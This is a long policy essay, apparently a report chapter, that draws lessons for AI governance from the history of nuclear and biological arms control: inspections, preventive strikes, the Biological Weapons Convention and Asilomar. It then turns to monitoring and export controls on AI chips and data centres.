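In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They had some reason to, since Soviet scientists would have had to stop before building a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

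The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty offered them help with peaceful nuclear technology and a vague promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

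IAEA inspectors audit a plant's nuclear material by taking the opening stock, adding what has arrived, subtracting what has left, and comparing the result with what they measure at the plant. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. These checks work well for material that a government has declared, but in the 1980s Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors, partly at a site they were visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

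President John F. Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also mentioned a possible 25, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) quotes him as expecting, before he became president, that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In January 2026, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

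Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so his numbers are warnings, not a neutral estimate of what would have happened without controls. The treaty was also not the only thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan with its own nuclear weapons, and many other countries never wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

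Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that published their figures, warns that states are relying more on nuclear weapons after decades of efforts to reduce their role.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Arms races are wasteful because two rivals that each double their forces spend heavily and end up with the same relative strength as before. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals don't simply agree to stop because of what they call the transparency–security trade-off. A government could prove that it was not cheating by letting its rival look everywhere, but the rival would see other things as well. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears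 the other will cheat, inadequate because such proof is possible.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret work produces a weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the monitoring state notices work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the agreement, which the cheater would lose if the other side found out. *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon, *k* is the cost of the work, and *δ* makes future gains and losses count for slightly less than present ones. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. The agreement collapses if the work succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the work fails but the monitors notice it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain minus the cost of the work.

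Better monitoring raises *τ* and so makes cheating less attractive. The monitoring state therefore needs a minimum amount of openness to be reassured. Above some maximum, however, it learns so much about its rival's weak points that it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The model also predicts that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however valuable the weapon. This assumes that each government knows what the other stands to gain and lose. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more practical objection that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

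### Three inspections or seven

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning nuclear tests broke down over inspections. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send people to look at suspicious sites. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The following year the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send in spies.

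In a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his opposition to all inspections but would accept no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. He thought he was agreeing to an American proposal, because the Soviet side believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present. In February 1963 Washington reduced its demand to seven. Khrushchev would not go above three, and in July he withdrew that offer.

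In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors on the ground, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

The Soviet Union had a military reason to keep inspectors out. A top-secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite in the online appendix to their article, concluded that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find targets for an attack on its nuclear forces. This is an American guess about Soviet thinking, but Soviet behaviour supports it, since in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no nuclear forces for inspectors to find.

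The trade-off doesn't explain as well why the talks failed over the difference between three and seven inspections. A spy who had already made three visits would probably not have learned much more from another four. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and the confusion over Dean's offer can't have made it easier for either leader to change his number.

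The superpowers later found ways to reach agreement without revealing too many secrets. In 1972 they limited long-range missiles, which satellites could count in their silos. Medium-range missiles were harder to check because their launchers could move at night. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. For the 1987 treaty they designed a more limited system that covered only one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

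The sensor had changed, but so had the views of Soviet political leaders, who had by then concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman gives such shifts more weight in her later work. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises her argument that leadership changes and other political upheavals can make arms control possible.

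Iraq had much more to fear from inspectors. After it lost the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched it for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Meanwhile, the United States supported plots to overthrow its ruler, Saddam Hussein, and the CIA placed spies among the inspectors. Saddam lived in presidential palaces that were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the office that concealed weapons work also protected him. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

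### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

Several governments have attacked nuclear plants instead of inspecting them. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German nuclear programme. The table lists the main attacks since then that were not part of a general war, and also includes the 2026 strikes on Iran, which were.

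| Target | Aim | Damage | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel wanted to destroy the Osirak reactor before it started up | Bombs wrecked the reactor | Disputed | Started a larger, secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel wanted to destroy a suspected reactor at al-Kibar before it started up | Bombs wrecked the building | No known second reactor | Denied everything and cleared the site |
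| Iran, about 2009–2010 | Saboteurs wanted to slow enrichment at Natanz without a war | About 1,000 centrifuges broke | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States wanted to cripple enrichment | Heavy damage at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Estimates run from a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
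| Iran, 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked nuclear sites as part of a wider war | Further damage, including at Natanz | Hard to estimate without inspectors | Struck back at Israel and at targets in the Gulf, including data centres |

Historians have argued most about Iraq. Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France, was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. If Iraq had diverted material from it, inspectors or French technicians might well have noticed, and France would probably have cut off the fuel. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the Israeli attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted to gain experience at Osirak that would have been useful if it had later obtained a better reactor that nobody inspected. Israel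 therefore misjudged the reactor, though its concern about what Iraq might do later had some basis.

After the attack, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to *Operation Opera Redux*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. *Operation Opera Redux* calls this outcome a "preventive war paradox", in which a successful operation leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

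The attack's defenders can cite the same history. After losing its reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was slower and more difficult, and ran the programme very inefficiently. It therefore had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. If the attack kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1990, even a few years' delay mattered a great deal.

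This argument has two weaknesses. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would start a war against a much stronger coalition ten years later. It's also hard to say how long the attack delayed a weapons programme that Iraq had not yet begun. Crediting Israel with a delay means assuming that Iraq would soon have started a programme anyway, which may be true but isn't proved by the destruction of Osirak.

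Syria is a better example for those who favour force. The reactor at al-Kibar was probably meant to produce plutonium, and North Korea probably helped build it. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article on the later war with Iran, says the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. But Syria is not known to have built another reactor before its government fell in 2024. In 2014 the Islamic State group captured the area around the site, and a working reactor there would have been alarming. Unlike Syria's chemical weapons, a reactor is too big to move to another building.

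The attack on Iran's centrifuges at Natanz used malicious software, later named Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. But IAEA inspectors stayed in the country, and the agency's cameras recorded workers removing the broken centrifuges.

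In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined in with 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs, dropping most of them on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later spoke of up to two years. When the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran responded to the attacks by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify where this uranium was, and this made it harder to measure how much the bombing had achieved.

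By the time of the 2026 strikes, inspectors had been away from Fordow and Natanz for months, so outsiders had no reliable starting point for estimating how much further the strikes would delay the programme. The attackers had aims in that war beyond the nuclear programme, but they would have had less reason to strike Natanz again if they had believed that the 2025 strikes had solved the problem.

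### When force helps

Several of these attacks fit a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer suggested in the Belfer Center brief in 2011. A country that has only begun nuclear work may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may not find another supplier, as seems to have happened in Syria. A country partway there, like Iraq, may either give up or rebuild. A country that can already make its own fissile material (her example was Iran) can rebuild fairly quickly, and an attack may persuade undecided leaders that they need a bomb to prevent another attack. She calls the pattern a plausible hypothesis, and it rests on very few cases.

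The effect of bombing Iran's nuclear sites is not yet clear. The 2025 opinion article, written a few days into that year's war, warned that the attack might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Seven months later, Kristensen and Korda did not count Iran among the nuclear-armed states, but seven months is too short to judge, particularly when nobody can inspect the sites.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys countries that bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s but did not. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, both political scientists, also compiled a list of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. In a statistical analysis, they found that states were more likely to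 attack or seriously consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the target was a harsh dictatorship, and when the two governments' foreign policies were far apart.

This finding makes the effects of attacks harder to judge. States tend to bomb countries that are already hostile to them, and a hostile country under threat may expand its nuclear programme whether or not anyone bombs it. Iraq, for example, was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave it another reason to want a bomb. So if programmes grow after attacks, the attacks may be only part of the cause. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence from inside Iraq is more convincing on this point than a simple comparison of countries that were attacked with countries that were not.

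An attack can delay a nuclear programme that depends on a few buildings that are expensive and slow to replace. It doesn't remove what the engineers know, which is presumably why Israel also killed scientists. The target also learns what to hide. Iraq responded to the loss of one conspicuous reactor with secret enrichment work, and Iran had put Fordow under a mountain years before anyone bombed it. A programme's vulnerability can therefore change, and a government that expects an attack has a strong reason to reduce it.

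How the attacker uses the delay matters as much as how long it lasts. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya each offered at some point to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. She thinks strikes may make such bargains harder. Ending Iraq's programme took a lost war and years of inspections, and inspectors discovered important parts of it only after Saddam's son-in-law fled the country in a family quarrel.

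### What AI researchers take from the nuclear case

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Few recommend copying a nuclear institution unchanged. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these also stress that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Several treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning. If an AI treaty would preserve one country's lead, that country's rivals will probably see it as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's proposal.

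The philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got into the wartime American bomb project despite its tight security. He concludes that an AI developer cannot leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system and count on secrecy to give it time, because rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe are struck by how seriously governments discussed international control of the bomb between 1944 and 1951, when the shock of the new weapon made radical ideas respectable. They suggest that AI could create a similar opportunity, though the earlier discussions ended without an agreement.

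Hendrycks and colleagues apply nuclear deterrence to AI, proposing that rival states discourage each other from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage such attempts. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposing that a limited group hold the most advanced AI and share its benefits under agreed rules of use.

When scholars contrast AI with nuclear weapons, they stress most that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies build it, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two. They argue that AI has no equivalent of the line between running a power station and making bomb material. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas they agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was dangerous.

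Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should mostly set rules for how states and companies behave, rather than try to restrict the technology itself. They see one useful similarity to nuclear weapons, which is that AI depends on scarce chips. Baker, in another work that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on the chips and engineers developed the methods in advance.

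Inspecting chips would involve the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. Daley applies their work to AI and finds that data centres are large enough to see but that one may serve researchers, paying customers and the military at once. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit could also learn how fast the country can bring its chips into use and which sites do secret work.

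Daley adds that as AI gets better at analysing data, an inspecting country can deduce more from records that look harmless, including old records it has kept. Nuclear inspectors did not face this difficulty to the same degree. Governments may respond by handing over less, which makes their rivals more doubtful and leads them to demand more. Daley proposes that any monitoring system should let the inspected side verify exactly what information leaves the building. The missile-factory sensor of 1987 did something like this for a physical object, but he concedes that nobody has shown such a system can work for AI against a determined state.

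Inspectors would learn less from even a perfect count of chips than from a count of uranium. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on computing hardware, but in a work that Hatz reviews they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They also see no direct nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, because copying a warhead requires more fissile material.

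## Biological weapons and laboratory pathogens: small facilities and a hazard that copies itself

A biological weapons programme can use much the same equipment as a brewery or a vaccine maker, in a building that looks like any other laboratory, whereas a nuclear programme needs large plants that satellites can find and bombers can hit. During the Gulf War of 1991, American-led air forces bombed Iraq for six weeks but left al-Hakam, its main plant for making biological agents, untouched because they did not know what it was. Iraq later told inspectors that the plant made animal feed. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it announced that two trailers found in Iraq were mobile germ factories. American investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

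A pathogen, meaning a microbe that causes disease, can also multiply. Gas from a leaking shell harms people nearby and then disperses, but one infected traveller can start an outbreak on another continent. By the time doctors notice the outbreak, destroying the laboratory it came from would not stop it. Some pathogens, such as anthrax, hardly ever pass from person to person, so an accident with them stays fairly local, but a contagious one can spread for decades. The world eventually eradicated smallpox, but that took a good vaccine, a virus that infected only humans and an intensive global campaign of about ten years.

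### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers doubted their military value, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some scientists also argued that continued American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It now has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep pathogens in types and amounts suited to peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines.

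The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted it down. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, whose subjects now include laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives the record as 113 declarations in a year, which means more than 70 members sent nothing that year. The unit, which does the treaty's administrative work, has grown from three staff to four. It notes that biological weapons are easier to develop, move and hide than other weapons of mass destruction.

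The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how big it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before they had seen the main military laboratories.

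Many Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. It had in fact stopped making biological weapons, but a treaty without inspections gave it no good way to prove this.

### Why the verification talks failed

In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would require declarations and allow visits. After six years the chairman, Tibor Tóth, reduced a 343-page draft full of unresolved disagreements to a 218-page compromise. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported it as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that many delegates were shocked because the United States also rejected the idea of any legally binding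 protocol.

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave his government's reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model. Only a limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

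Mahley also feared for commercial secrets. A drug factory's capacity shows how large a market its owner expects, and its efficiency may depend on how its equipment is arranged. The draft let companies withhold such information from inspectors, but doing so might make them look as if they were hiding a weapon. The United States also had the largest declared programme of biodefence, or research into protection against biological attack. Full declarations could expose its weak points, while exemptions would give a cheating government somewhere to hide weapons work.

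In terms of the features compared here, biology has poor distinguishability and high integration with ordinary industry, which makes verification hard on both counts.

Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violation, because declarations, visits and short-notice investigations would together make a government less confident that it could keep a violation secret. James Leonard, who had negotiated the original treaty for the United States, told Congress that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its faults (introduction to Mahley 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

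The supporters can point to Iraq, where inspectors did uncover a biological programme. After 1991 UN inspectors discovered that the country had imported far more material for growing microbes than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, and the inspectors later had al-Hakam demolished. But the inspectors had four years in a defeated country and far greater powers than the protocol offered, and Iraq still hid the weapons themselves until Saddam's son-in-law defected in August 1995.

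Export controls also divided the negotiators. Western countries coordinate theirs through an informal body called the Australia Group. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, says that Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the group and let a country that was refused equipment appeal to a panel of experts. To defend a refusal, the seller would have had to prove that the buyer had a weapons programme, which would have revealed the seller's intelligence sources. Russia wanted the protocol to set amounts of each pathogen that a laboratory could hold without suspicion, and to exclude evidence from defectors. Ward thinks Russia was protecting a weapons programme that had never ended.

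He concludes that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Broad support for the chairman's text counts against this, though countries that accepted it as a basis for decisions might not have signed it. American politics also mattered. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell thought the previous administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol.

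Members are negotiating about verification again, in a working group they set up in 2022. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (September 2026) reported that the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations and that members still disagreed deeply about export controls.

### Two releases, one of them still unexplained

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought for years that the meat explanation was plausible. In 1992, after Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. They mapped the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.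 Farm animals had died further along the same line. Tissue samples that local pathologists had kept showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

This evidence shows that the laboratory released anthrax and that at least 66 people died. The full death toll is uncertain because the KGB took the hospital records. The usual explanation of the leak, that workers forgot to replace a filter, comes mainly from a defector who was not there. According to Ward, Russian diplomats at the protocol talks kept blaming meat even after Yeltsin's admission. They also opposed any power to investigate suspicious outbreaks.

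In 1977 a type of influenza that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It was genetically almost identical to strains from about 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they pass between people, so this one had very probably spent the intervening years in a freezer. Most researchers who have studied it think that human activity brought it back, but they disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a trial of a live-virus vaccine. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied at the time that their laboratories were responsible, and nobody has produced records that would settle the question. There is little support for the idea that anyone released it deliberately.

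The 1977 epidemic was fairly mild because most people over about 25 already had some immunity. But descendants of the virus circulated until 2009, when a new pandemic strain displaced them. If a single freezer was the source, securing it in 1978 would not have stopped the virus, which was already spreading from person to person.

The Convention would not have prevented this kind of accident, because it permits peaceful work on pathogens and leaves laboratory safety to governments. Missing records are also one reason scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory.

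### Asilomar and the voluntary pause

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own work before anything went wrong. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, a method called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and then spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

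About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without special rules. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if somebody fell ill. Participants agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments. They agreed that most others could go ahead with precautions that matched their estimated danger, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

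The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into conditions for its grants in 1976. It began to relax the conditions within about three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

Agreement was easier than it would have been later. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the same public funders, who could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Genentech, the first company built on the method, didn't open until 1976, so hardly anyone had a product to protect. The scientists who called for the pause also did the research, and would have been among the first to fall ill if an experiment had gone wrong.

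The hazard feared at Asilomar has not appeared in half a century. The precautions can't be the main reason, because scientists did vastly more of these experiments after the rules loosened. Tests in the late 1970s also suggested that the usual laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to spread among people. Some biologists concluded that the rules had wasted years of work, but nobody had done those tests in 1975, and the rules were easy to relax once the results came in. Under Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, the public had carried the risk while scientists looked for proof, whereas the researchers at Asilomar accepted a delay that turned out to do fairly little harm.

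The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons. A voluntary agreement could restrain people who wanted grants and published their work, but not a secret military programme.

AI today is more like biology after Genentech than before it. Companies with competing products train the most capable models, and they have no common funder that could withdraw its money. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no major developer is known to have done so in response.

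### Is biology a useful comparison for AI?

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between biological and AI risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which medicine understands better every year. AI could also do damage through computer networks, infrastructure, markets and political institutions, few of which were built to withstand such an attack. Governments and health services spend trillions of dollars a year on health and can redirect much of it in a pandemic. Manheim estimated that at most a few thousand people worked on managing AI risks, with perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Biologists have established rules for reporting diseases and handling pathogens, and generally accept them because the rules protect their own health.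 He found no equivalent rules in AI, and many AI researchers opposed having any.

Manheim called the effect of the European Union's AI Act unclear, but the Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. He also understates violations of the biological weapons ban when he describes those in recent decades as a few small, unsuccessful attempts. The Soviet programme was large and took years to discover, and the United States still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

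Several of the differences he lists are also about institutions, which people can change. If biology has a working system for reporting accidents and AI does not, that is a reason to study biology's system. His point about the range of targets is better because it concerns the hazard itself. Someone who planned for AI as if it were a disease would prepare for too few kinds of attack.

In the comments, a reader called Steve objected that an analogy cannot be good or bad in general. He wrote that he and Manheim have very similar hearts and blood vessels but probably quite different taste in films. Manheim replied that people were using the comparison carelessly. He accepted that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it looks powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. But he strongly opposed the general claim that AI should be regulated like pathogens.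 When another reader doubted that anyone understands the immune system well, Manheim answered that medicine at least has reliable, if expensive, ways to test a treatment, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

Steve has the stronger argument, and by his standard the comparison is most useful for thinking about release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot collect every copy, just as a laboratory could not have recalled the 1977 flu. Destroying the original data centre would leave the other copies in place. Any control that depends on preventing release has to work beforehand, as the Asilomar rules were meant to.

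A virus spreads without anyone's help, but a person has to copy an AI model's files and find hardware to run them, unless the AI system can do both itself. People who recover from a virus usually gain some immunity, and vaccination eventually ended smallpox. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model can run it years later, with its abilities unchanged.

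## AI data centres and chips: whether AI's physical inputs can be monitored or destroyed

Nobody can recall an AI model once copies are circulating. But to train a leading model, a developer needs a building full of specialised chips and enough electricity for a city. People who want to contain AI therefore treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium, as the scarce ingredient that outsiders can find. Some want governments to count the chips, and others want governments to be ready to destroy them.

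### Why chips look controllable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for controlling AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two of the four properties of compute they start from are that it is detectable and excludable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, with large cooling systems and power lines. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts (MW) in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users by disconnecting it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the encryption method RSA in the 1970s.

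Compute is also easy to count. The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × p × u × t

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed that engineers achieve in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who has counted the chips can work out the most training a site could have done since the last visit, whatever its owner claims.

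Finally, very few companies can make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, which developers use to train most models. The table gives Sastry and colleagues' ratings of the ingredients of AI and of the finished product.

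| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A trained model is hard to detect and count because one copy can run on modest hardware, and thieves may steal unpublished models. Sastry and colleagues therefore think governments need to oversee training as well as regulate how people use models. They acknowledge that a small, specialised model could be dangerous without much compute, and that a country cut off from foreign chips has a reason to make its own. A government that decides who may use large computers could also abuse that power.

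The leading AI data centres are now very easy to spot. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 MW, roughly what 165,000 American homes use. The paper no longer considers a 100 MW data centre large enough to train the most advanced models. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. An agreement to control compute would therefore need far fewer participants than the ozone treaty did, though they would include the richest companies in the world.

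### Export controls and smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The policy is meant to preserve an American lead rather than prevent accidents, but it still tests whether a government can control where chips go.

The results are mixed. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, but smugglers have supplied some of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be more chips than Abilene had in December 2025, though of older and slower types. If inspectors could not estimate the number of missing chips more precisely than this, they could not rule out a secret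 data centre.

Governments also change their minds about which chips to restrict. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including the H200. On the same day, President Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

Even a complete embargo would work slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so a country that lost its suppliers could keep training models for years on the hardware it already had, though it would fall further behind.

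### The case for force

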